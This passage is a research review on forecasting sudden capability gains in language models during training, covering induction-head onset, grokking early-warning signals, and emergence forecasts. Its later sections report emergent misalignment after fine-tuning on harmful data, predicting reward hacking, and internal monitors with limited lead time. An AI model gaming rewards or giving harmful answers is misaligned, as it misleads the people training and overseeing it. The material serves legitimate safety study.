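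The best evidence from clamping experiments is for induction heads, where supplying finished parts of the circuit shortened the plateau or made the improvement smooth. That result is consistent with a circuit whose parts depend on each other. It doesn't rule out an event that normally helps one of those parts form, because supplying the finished part would make that event unnecessary.

The learning-rate prediction is exact only for small steps of plain gradient descent, where doubling the rate halves the number of steps needed to cover the same path. Adam or large steps can change the path. Doubling the rate also makes instabilities occur earlier, so an earlier jump could be evidence for either steady growth or a trigger from the optimizer. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to check whether a loss spike came before the jump in each run. Andreyev and Beneventano changed the learning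 rate during training, but they did so to study the spikes.

Researchers often compare seeds, but similar timing between them doesn't identify what set off the jump. The jump came at about the same time in all three of Chen and colleagues' BERT runs. Steady growth from similar starting conditions would produce that agreement, and so would anything else the runs shared, including the learning-rate schedule. Running several seeds under each of two schedules would show whether the jump's timing depends on the schedule.

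## Can the moment of onset be predicted while a model trains?

A precursor is useful for forecasting an onset only if it appears early enough and is rare in runs without an onset. For induction heads, researchers have forecast the onset from the training settings before a run starts and from signals inside the network during the run. A forecast from the settings is the same for every run that shares them, so only a signal from within the run can show which random seeds will have an earlier onset.

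### Forecasts from batch size and context length

Aoyama and colleagues fitted an equation for the number of parameter updates, U, before induction heads begin to form:

U = T / (B^0.37 · C^0.62), with T = e^13.26 ≈ 574,000

B is the batch size (the number of texts in each update), and C is the context size (the length of each text in tokens). To date the onset, the researchers fitted three connected straight lines to the curve of the strongest head's induction attention and took the point where the first two meet, so U marks the start of the rise. The fit used 29 of their own models and six Pythia models.

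The Pythia models have a batch size of 1,024 and a context size of 2,048. For these settings, the equation gives

U ≈ 574,000 / (13.0 × 113) ≈ 391 updates

tokens ≈ 391 × 1,024 × 2,048 ≈ 0.82 billion

An earlier preprint by Aoyama and colleagues also gave T as 750,000, which would mean 511 updates and 1.1 billion tokens. The equation in the version published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, has only e^13.26, which implies 0.82 billion tokens.

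Doubling the batch size reduces the predicted number of updates by 23%, but it raises the number of tokens by 55% because each update uses twice as many. Doubling the context size reduces updates by 35% and raises tokens by 30%. The equation leaves out model size because it had no significant effect (p = 0.97).

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the equation's accuracy, because both numbers include the factor B × C, which is known before training and ranged from about 500 to 2 million. A harder test was to fit the equation to four fifths of the models and predict the number of updates for the rest. In five such tests, the equation explained 77 to 93% of the variation.

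The researchers also trained models at six settings with three seeds each. The table compares the equation's predictions with the average number of updates they observed.

| Batch size | Context size | Predicted updates | Observed updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
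| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The equation tends to overestimate how much a longer context or a larger batch shortens the wait. At a batch size of 16, doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens shortened it by 11%, not the predicted 35%. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 shortened it by 16%, not the predicted 40%, though this comparison is less certain because the checkpoints near those onsets were 100 million tokens apart. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that the benefits of a longer context level off while the right token becomes harder to find. If so, the equation is least reliable for long contexts such as Pythia's.

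Measurements on public models also suggest that its predictions are too early there. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) found that the best induction score in Pythia was about 0.02 after 1.07 billion tokens and 0.93 at the next checkpoint, after 2.1 billion. The rise therefore began later than the predicted 0.82 billion tokens, even though the fit included Pythia models.

The discrepancy is larger for OLMo, which was not used to fit the equation. OLMo models process about 4 million tokens per update, so the equation predicts an onset at 1.1 to 1.5 billion tokens for any context size between 1,024 and 4,096. Howe found that the first-generation OLMo model's ability to copy repeated text was still below the onset threshold at 8 billion tokens and passed it by 12 billion. The comparison is rough because Howe measured the onset from behaviour, while the equation predicts an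 onset measured from attention. The equation also leaves out the learning rate, which Aoyama and colleagues kept the same in all the models they trained.

### The previous-token head as a warning

Howe's main experiments concern forecasts within a run, which need two measures of quality. Lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and the onset. The false-alarm rate is the share of onset-free runs in which the alarm sounds. Neither measure is meaningful alone, because an alarm at step 1 of every run has the longest possible lead time, and an alarm that never sounds has no false alarms.

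Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The training data was an artificial language in which each token depended on the one before it and passages repeated at varying distances. The distances had to vary because models could otherwise copy from a fixed position without forming an induction head. Howe measured how well each model continued repeated random sequences, called its copy advantage, and dated the onset to when this reached 2 nats in two consecutive tests. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

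The alarm went off when the strongest previous-token head in the first layer reached an attention score of 0.10. The alarms came in nearly the same order as the onsets, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 means identical order. The median lead time was 975 steps, or about 15% of the training before the onset.

For comparison, Howe tried an alarm that went off when the training loss fell below 2.077, the threshold that worked best in hindsight. Its rank correlation was also 0.977, but its median lead time was 50 steps, and in the worst case it came 25 steps after the onset. It ranked the runs well because it detected the change as it happened. Howe had planned to compare the two alarms by rank correlation alone, which would have made them look equally good. Small early improvements in copying were almost unrelated to the timing of the onset (−0.03).

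The onset step varied little between seeds, so the alarm had limited room to improve on a constant forecast. Predicting step 6,525 for every run would have been off by at most 875 steps. To measure the improvement, Howe used 15 of the runs to choose an interval that should contain the onset in 90% of new runs. This 300-step interval, from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, contained the onset in all of the other 15 runs.

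### Blind tests and a change of rule

Howe then fixed the threshold and the interval, recorded them publicly, and applied them once to new runs. The interval contained the onset in all ten runs with a wider model and less repetition in the data, and in nine of ten runs with a different artificial language. The median lead time was again about 1,000 steps in both tests. Each test also included three runs in which induction heads could not form, and the alarm did not go off in any of these six runs.

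A fixed delay turned out to work only when training moved at a similar speed. Halving the learning rate made the time between alarm and onset 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The alarm's position as a proportion of the wait changed much less. Across 80 runs, including ones that used a modified alarm described below, it sounded after a median of 84% of the steps before the onset, with a range from 74 to 90%. Howe therefore replaced the fixed delay with a proportional rule:

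onset step = 1.11 to 1.36 × alarm step

In a third blind test, at a learning rate not used in earlier runs, the onset fell within this interval in all five runs. But the new interval is much wider. An alarm at step 5,500 gives a forecast of 6,105 to 7,480, a span of 1,375 steps, compared with the 1,750-step range that contained all 30 original onsets. Five successes with such a wide interval are modest evidence. The actual ratios were more impressive, ranging from 1.16 to 1.23, close to the expected 1.19.

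In the two-weight network, a lower learning rate lengthens every stage by the same factor, so steady growth would produce a constant proportion, while an outside event at a fixed step would not. This doesn't explain why the proportion is 84% or why it was similar in different languages, and Howe leaves both questions open.

The warning comes late, when only about a sixth of the wait remains. Until then, the rule gives only a lower limit on the step of onset. For example, if there has been no warning by step 10,000, onset before step 11,100 is unlikely.

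### Runs in which nothing could emerge

To measure false alarms, Howe trained models that could not form induction heads, because a model that has not formed them when a run stops early might have done so later. Ten were trained on the original language without any repetition, and five had only one layer. The alarm did not go off for any of them.

That test was easier than Howe had expected. Outside the repeated passages, the probabilities for the next token in the original language depended only on the current token. In the ten runs without repetition, a previous-token head therefore could not help predict the next token, and the highest score was 0.061.

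Howe then built a language in which the next token also depended on the token before the current one. This made previous-token heads useful even when no induction head could use their output. The alarm went off in all ten runs where induction heads could not form, between steps 650 and 4,400. Natural text is probably more like this language than the first, since the last two words usually predict the next one better than the last word alone. A previous-token head in an ordinary language model is therefore weak evidence that an induction head will follow.

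The remedy was a combined alarm, which Howe had specified before the experiment. It sounds only if the previous-token score and a small improvement in copying both pass their thresholds in the same test. Either can happen without the other, since a previous-token head may form because it helps with ordinary prediction, and the copying measure briefly rose too early in two of ten runs. The combined alarm gave no false alarms in ten blocked runs in either language. In ten runs of the second language where induction heads could form, it ranked the onsets in the correct order and sounded a median of 1,900 steps before them.

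The combined alarm can't sound until the behaviour has begun to change, so it would give no advance warning of an ability that shows no partial improvement before its onset. Its false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Howe reports no false alarms from the combined signal in 33 blocked runs, but even if all those runs were equally good tests, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

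In seven sets of public Pythia and OLMo checkpoints, the previous-token head also appeared before the ability to copy. These checkpoints can't show whether the head predicts differences in when copying appears, because each setting has only one run. All five Pythia models that Howe examined acquired the ability between the same two checkpoints.

Howe's paper is a single-author preprint, and no independent group is known to have replicated it. The public record of the predictions is in Howe's own code repository, not with an outside registry. The forecasts within runs concern one ability in small models, and earlier research had already identified that ability's precursor.

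### Early warnings of grokking

Researchers who study grokking have mostly looked for signals that don't require knowledge of the circuit. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used oscillations in the training loss as the signal. They trained small transformers on modular arithmetic and measured the strength of the oscillations as the variance of the loss over the first 400 steps, after removing its slow trend. Across many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, those with strong early oscillations tended to be the ones with high accuracy on new examples after 10,000 steps.

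This forecasts whether a network will generalize, not when. The comparison included settings where networks failed to generalize, but it consisted of two heat maps with no alarm threshold, so it gives no false-alarm rate. High learning rates could also strengthen the oscillations without leading to grokking. A network that has not generalized by step 10,000 may still do so later, so Notsawo and colleagues estimated the usual generalization time for each amount of training data and stopped 1,000 steps after it.

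The geometry of the loss gives a signal that can sound at a particular step. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, took two random batches, A and B, and tested whether the order of their gradient steps mattered:

defect = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η g_A‖ · ‖η g_B‖)

Here θ_AB is the result of a step on A followed by a step on B, θ_BA is the result of the same steps in the opposite order, and g_A and g_B are the two gradients. The defect is zero if neither step changes the gradient of the other batch, and it grows when the loss is strongly curved. The alarm triggers when the defect is above 20 and also more than ten times its early level.

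Xu applied it to two tasks: SCAN, which translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and Dyck, which tracks how deeply parentheses are nested. On SCAN, the alarm came before generalization in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked. On Dyck, it came first in 14 or 15 of 15 runs (the paper gives both figures). Some lead times were very long. In the slowest SCAN run, the alarm came at step 3,000 and the network generalized at step 115,000.

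However, such an early alarm gives little information about when a model will generalize. Two SCAN runs with the same learning rate both triggered the alarm at step 1,500, but one generalized at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Three Dyck runs triggered it at step 200 and generalized at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500.

Xu also fitted a power law to the lead time:

lead time = 0.149 × (generalization step)^1.18

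The fit for SCAN is very close (R² = 0.99), but it can't forecast onset on its own because the generalization step is unknown in advance. The fit is close partly because the lead time nearly equals the generalization step when alarms come early. Even an alarm that always sounded at step 1,000 would produce a close fit for slow runs, with an exponent above 1.

The test on runs without grokking is incomplete. Xu reports no false positives in six control runs without weight decay, but this means only that none of them grokked, not that the alarm never went off. In earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, the curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in runs that never grokked, well above the tenfold part of the alarm threshold, so some of those runs may have set it off. This paper, too, is a single-author preprint with no known independent replication.

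### A signal with a measured false-alarm rate

In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) report both lead times and false alarms. At each step they recorded the probability that a transformer assigned to the correct answer on 100 training examples, and summarized the spread of these probabilities with 19 numbers. They divided training into short windows and fitted a linear rule for how the numbers changed within each one. The signal is the part of the change that this rule does not reproduce, which is large when the network's outputs are changing in a complicated way.

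Their test set had five runs that grokked and 12 that did not. They tried several alarm thresholds, each a multiple of the signal's usual level in the same run.

| Alarm threshold | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the usual level | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times, in two consecutive windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times the usual level | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not given |

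Wang and colleagues chose the middle threshold in advance, and only four of its ten alarms were correct. The 95% confidence interval for the median lead time was 142 to 2,426 steps. On another group of seeds, the same threshold produced almost no alarms and detected none of the runs that grokked.

The signal looks much better by a different measure. In a random pair of one grokking run and one non-grokking run, the grokking run would have the higher score about 93% of the time. That figure averages over all possible thresholds and doesn't depend on when the alarm sounds. Someone watching a single run has to choose a threshold beforehand and needs the alarm to come before the onset.

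Spectral measures are harder to judge. Hennick and Corlouer (2026) tested one based on the physical concept of heat capacity in four settings with sudden transitions but, according to Howe, reported neither lead times nor false-alarm rates. In Howe's own experiments, a spectral signal that had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning failed on new runs, giving false alarms and mostly detecting the experimenter's intervention instead of the coming generalization.

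### The date of the onset affects the lead time

Lead times from different studies are not directly comparable, because researchers date the onset differently. Wang and colleagues dated it to the first training step with 99% test accuracy. That step comes near the end of the rise in accuracy, so the reported lead time may include part of the rise.

Xu used two definitions of onset for the same Dyck seeds and learning rate. The main analysis required at least 98% accuracy in three consecutive tests, while elsewhere the paper used the first step with 95% accuracy.

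| Seed | Alarm | Lead time to sustained 98% | Lead time to first 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | Step 200 | 2,700 steps | 400 steps |
| 137 | Step 200 | 4,200 steps | 1,200 steps |
| 2024 | Step 200 | 7,300 steps | 800 steps |

For the last seed, the warning appears nine times as long under the stricter definition. Dyck accuracy can fluctuate, so a single high score may not last. Both definitions are valid, but a claim about early warning is hard to interpret unless it specifies which event the warning precedes.

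### Internal progress without an onset

Howe also analysed 466 grokking runs. Some of these provide an answer, for modular arithmetic, to the earlier question of how often a network makes internal progress without later improving. In one group, the network had formed the right internal structure, but something else prevented it from generalizing. These blocked runs showed more apparent progress than the successful runs did before onset, so no forecasting method could detect the successful runs while keeping false alarms at or below 5%.

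The results were better for networks that classified handwritten digits. A forecast that combined several signals had a median lead time of 10,400 steps on new seeds, about 60% of the delay before generalization. It failed when Howe changed the training method in ways that broke the link between the weight norm and the timing of generalization, because the forecast relied on the norm to avoid false alarms.

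A simpler measure of the network's internal representations still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning after the change, but it was prone to false alarms when blocked runs resembled successful ones. Howe got a more robust forecast by requiring both this measure and a weight norm within a range that earlier experiments had linked to generalization. This forecast had a median lead time of 12,400 steps and missed no onsets. Thresholds fitted to the digit networks didn't work for modular arithmetic, or vice versa.

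## What does this imply for sudden capability gains in large models?

Howe's forecasts concerned one well-understood ability in small models. Developers and policymakers want warning of abilities such as deceiving people or writing malicious software in much larger models, where nobody has mapped the relevant circuits. The research on small models still partly applies to these larger ones, though more in its general patterns than in its specific numbers.

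### What carries over

The parts of the induction circuit formed in the same order in public models. In OLMo-2, for example, the best previous-token score after 1 billion training tokens was 0.22, about twice Howe's alarm threshold, but the model was still no better at predicting repeated text. By 21 billion tokens, it could copy. Barez and colleagues mention a similar case, in which circuits for recalling facts form before a model learns the facts.

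Some factors that influence when induction heads appear may also influence the timing of other abilities. Aoyama and colleagues cite evidence that batch size affects the onset of syntactic attention structure much as it affects the onset of induction heads. They leave open whether the onset of other abilities is also independent of model size, as it is for induction heads.

Waiting times and alarm thresholds transfer poorly to new models and tasks. The equation for induction heads predicted that they would appear in OLMo several billion tokens earlier than they did, and Howe's grokking thresholds failed when applied to a different task.

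### Why forecasts are hard to extend

For most capabilities, nobody knows of a precursor. Researchers could record thousands of internal signals and look for one that changed before a jump, but some would change then by coincidence. If each of 1,000 signals has a 1% chance of changing noticeably just before the jump, about ten will look like precursors. A real precursor would also have to change before the jump in new runs. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence for early warnings comes from looking back at finished runs.

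Developers usually train a frontier model only once, and a single run can't show how often an alarm is false. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, a developer would need 59 runs in which the capability could not form, with no false alarms. That is feasible for small models, but they may never acquire the capability in question. Timing is usually similar across seeds, which helps, but Barez and colleagues note that some runs differ substantially.

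A capability may also depend on many circuits that form at different times. Suppose it needs three, with onsets at steps 10,000, 40,000 and 90,000. The capability appears only at step 90,000, and even a perfect forecast of the first onset would be almost no help in predicting that step.

Onsets can be this far apart in real models. In OLMo 1B, Xu found that the induction circuit had formed by 23 billion tokens, but still only 7% of heads were acting as attention sinks at 117 billion. By the next checkpoint, at 264 billion, the share had reached 70%. In Pythia 1B and OLMoE, the share rose gradually. OLMoE was trained on the same collection of text as OLMo, and Pythia has a similar dense design but different data, so neither the data nor the design alone determines whether the change is sudden. The two OLMo checkpoints are also 147 billion tokens apart, so the rise between them may have been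 fairly slow.

### Jumps between releases

Benchmark records that compare only finished models can seem to show sudden learning. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, the best score on comparable terms rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. Over the same months, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, kept rising at a steady rate.

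The two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from different companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Neither score shows how the model acquired the skill. If a skill improved steadily from 0 to 60% over three months of training and the developer released only the final model, the public record would still show a jump.

The steady index doesn't show that learning was gradual, either. It averages over many skills, so it can hide jumps in each of them, just as the overall loss can. Only tests on closely spaced checkpoints from one training run can show how quickly a model learned something.

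### Fine-tuning weaker models to predict stronger ones

Forecasts across models answer another question, which is how good a model must be before an ability appears. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to answer it using only models that still performed at about the level of guessing. They compared models by pretraining loss, because models of different sizes with the same loss had similar scores. They described the score on a task as

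score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's loss, B is the score from guessing, and A is the rate of improvement. The aim is to predict E, the loss at which improvement begins.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task, made the improvement begin in weaker models. More examples moved the starting point further. With D examples, it followed

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. Suppose improvement begins at a loss of 2.2 nats with 10,000 examples, 2.1 with 1,000 and 2.0 with 100. Continuing the pattern to ten examples gives 1.9. Ten examples fit in an ordinary prompt, so a model with a loss below 1.9 should be able to start doing the task without fine-tuning.

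The researchers tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of public models. They fitted the formula to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and compared its predictions with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The four benchmarks were MMLU, grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and judgments of whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA). On all four, the predicted starting point was within 0.1 nats of the true one.

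Snell and colleagues then removed the better 3-billion-parameter checkpoints to test how early the method would still work. On MMLU and GSM8K, it worked with models trained with about a quarter of the computation that the first successful model needed. On CoLA and CommonsenseQA, it needed models trained with about half that computation. One GSM8K forecast failed even though an earlier one, based on weaker checkpoints, had succeeded. They attribute this failure to noise.

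Snell and colleagues made a forecast for a harder task, the programming problems in a benchmark called APPS. LLaMA 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters solved almost none of them. After fine-tuning the models on different amounts of data, the researchers predicted that improvement would begin at a loss 0.15 nats below the largest model's. In LLaMA 2's scaling law, that loss corresponds to about 325 billion parameters, more than four times the largest model's size, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test the prediction on. If an error of 0.1 nats counts as a success, a successful forecast at this scale can still be far off in model size.

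A developer also has to know which ability to look for and have examples to train on. Fine-tuning may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those of an AI agent. Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning shifts the point at which an ability starts to appear. It might speed up an internal change that would have happened anyway, or bring out an ability that the model already has.

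Forecasts reach much further once an ability has appeared. According to Snell and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 report predicted scores across a thousandfold range of computation for tasks that weaker models could already do to some extent.

### Measuring very low success rates

A score of zero can mean that a model never succeeds, or that it succeeds once in 50,000 attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, told these cases apart by having a model answer each question until one or two answers passed, or until it had made about 100,000 attempts. If r answers pass in K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K.

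If the loss on each token falls smoothly as models grow, the success rate P should depend on the number of parameters N as

P = exp(−cN^(−α))

Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line:

ln(−ln P) = ln c − α ln N

The researchers trained two series of models, one on computer code and the other on a mixture of code and general text. They fitted the line to models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion. They made one forecast from the average success rate on each test and another by fitting each question separately, also using the loss on the correct answers when a question was too hard for its success rate to be measured. The tests were HumanEval, which covers programming, and two BIG-Bench tasks on reasoning about dates and identifying films from emoji.

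| Task | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Films from emoji | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper emphasizes its first question-by-question forecast, which was off by only 0.05% of the actual value, but the forecast for films was off by 19%. The method was also tested only slightly beyond the models used in the fit, since the predicted model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest of them and needed about 2.6 times as much computation. The method doesn't yet work for multiple-choice questions, because correct guesses hide small improvements.

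The straight line often failed on another set of eight tasks, which required models to follow unusual patterns in a prompt. On five of them, success rose increasingly faster than the line, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. They could fit a curve to it afterwards but did not predict it.

A need for several reasoning steps wouldn't explain the acceleration. If every step must succeed, the slowest-improving step eventually limits the whole task, so growth slows compared with the line. Growth can speed up if a model has several circuits for the task and any one of them is enough. For example, suppose circuit A succeeds at a rate of exp(−8N^(−0.2)), circuit B succeeds at a rate of exp(−40N^(−0.8)), and the model uses the better one.

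| Relative model size | Circuit A | Circuit B | Model's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | almost 0% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.64% | 0.18% | 0.64% |
| 100 | 4.1% | 37% | 37% |

Someone who had measured only the two smaller models would extrapolate from circuit A and predict a 4.1% success rate for the largest. Even perfect measurements of the smaller models' success rates wouldn't reveal the second circuit.

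The evidence for this explanation is thin. A curve based on two circuits fitted the task data better than the straight line, but this is unsurprising because the curve has four adjustable constants to the line's two. Hu and colleagues call their test superficial and did not look for the circuits inside the models.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes another approach, in which researchers test models on simpler tasks whose scores correlate with an ability that appears later. This approach also requires knowing which ability to expect.

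### Abrupt change after pretraining

A model's behaviour can also change quickly during fine-tuning, the further training that follows pretraining. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful material, such as insecure code, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues then described a sharp transition in models fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added matrices called an adapter. They linked the transition to a spike in the gradient and a sudden turn in the direction of the adapter's weights.

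Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, could not confirm that link. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion parameters, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, and then on risky advice again. To detect a turn at step t, they compared the adapter's weights, v, five steps earlier and five steps later:

turn = cosine of the angle between (vₜ₋₅ − vₜ) and (vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

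The value is −1 if the weights keep moving in a straight line and +1 if they reverse direction. It spiked near step 200 in the first phase, but the spike didn't match the rise in harmful answers. It peaked many times in later phases, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

This is a failed replication in one model, and the comparison is loose because the turns came from a model with a very small adapter, while Rao and colleagues compared the spike with harmful answers from a model with a larger one. The experiment also shows how easily training data can create a misleading jump. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model almost immediately, and it then resisted further misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned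 again.

In a larger study, *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured more directly whether an internal signal comes before the harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they found seven directions in each model's internal vectors, one for each of seven traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. To find each direction, they instructed the model to show the trait or its opposite and took the difference between the average vectors in the two cases. During fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's average vector had moved along each direction and used those seven numbers to estimate the model's rate of harmful answers.

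They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of the answers were harmful. On datasets they had not used to build it, the internal monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of safe ones. A monitor based on the training loss missed 47% of dangerous checkpoints. But the internal monitor gave little advance warning, with a median lead time of zero. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four.

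The study's design partly explains this result. Nghiem and colleagues trained the monitor to estimate the current rate of harmful answers, so there was no reason to expect it to respond much earlier than the behaviour. They also tested the models only every ten steps, so an internal change that came a few steps earlier would show up at the same checkpoint as the behaviour. The study therefore doesn't rule out an earlier signal of another kind.

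The monitor also needed recalibration for new conditions. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the version that had worked best missed every dangerous checkpoint, and calibrating it on that model's own data reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and recalibration did not make it reliable.

Measurements taken before fine-tuning can predict the result but not its timing. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal response to a test question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also varied the learning-rate schedule, but found no strong case where this produced a better-aligned model with a similar or lower training loss. These results fit the idea that the original model and the data largely determine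 the outcome, but they don't show what happens during a sudden change.

Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce outputs that earn high rewards, but the model can learn to earn more reward while its answers become less useful to people, which researchers call reward hacking. Barez and colleagues report that Abahana and colleagues (2026) predicted future reward hacking from measurements during training, including the variety of the model's outputs and how far its behaviour had drifted. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that didn't, their predictive model would rank the first higher 82% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how early the warning comes or the false-alarm rate at a chosen threshold. The measurements also don't identify a circuit, so they can't show whether one formed before the behaviour changed. Nghiem and colleagues leave open whether their seven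 directions would work under reinforcement learning.

### What a developer could monitor

Barez and colleagues outline a procedure for acting on warnings during training. The developer chooses quantities to measure at each checkpoint, sets limits and responses in advance, intervenes if a measurement crosses its limit, and then tests whether the intervention worked. An intervention might mean changing the data or returning to an earlier checkpoint. Researchers have demonstrated individual steps, but Barez and colleagues know of no published system that carries out the whole procedure at scale.

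Checkpoints have to be closer together than the expected warning time. Howe's alarms typically came when about 16% of the wait remained. If the same proportion applied to an ability that appears after 300 billion tokens, the warning would come about 47 billion tokens earlier. A developer who tested the model every 100 billion tokens would often discover the warning and the ability at the same time.

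Ordinary tests of a checkpoint can miss an ability that is close to appearing. Fine-tuning a copy of the checkpoint on the task, as Snell and colleagues did, could reveal it sooner. Repeated sampling could detect success rates too low for a normal test, but making 100,000 attempts at each of 100 hard questions requires 10 million answers. For rare harmful answers, Barez and colleagues describe a method by Jones and colleagues (2025) that takes less computation. It uses the highest probabilities of a harmful answer in a small sample of queries to estimate the risk across up to a thousand times as many queries.

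Internal monitors are most useful for deciding when to run these expensive tests. The results on emergent misalignment support that use if the developer calibrates the monitor for the model and training method, but they don't support skipping behavioural tests when the monitor raises no alert.

The threshold for an alarm should depend on how much harm a missed warning or a false alarm would do. Biderman and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues summarize, studied forecasts of whether a model would memorize a particular training text. A missed warning could lead to training an expensive model that leaks the text, while a false alarm in a small trial run would waste only that run. If an alarm stops a frontier model's training, however, a false alarm is expensive too.

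If a developer doesn't want a model to have an ability at all, removing a precondition for that ability may be more practical than predicting when it will appear. In the Deep Ignorance project, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) filtered text related to biological hazards out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. According to Barez and colleagues, the models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, and the unwanted ability was hard to bring out even with deliberate fine-tuning. It is unclear whether such filtering would be effective and affordable for frontier models.

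Testing also has to continue after an ability appears or fails to appear. Howe found that the best induction score in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens of training, long after the circuit had formed. Fine-tuning can change behaviour within a few dozen steps, so a result from the end of pretraining may no longer describe the model that users receive.
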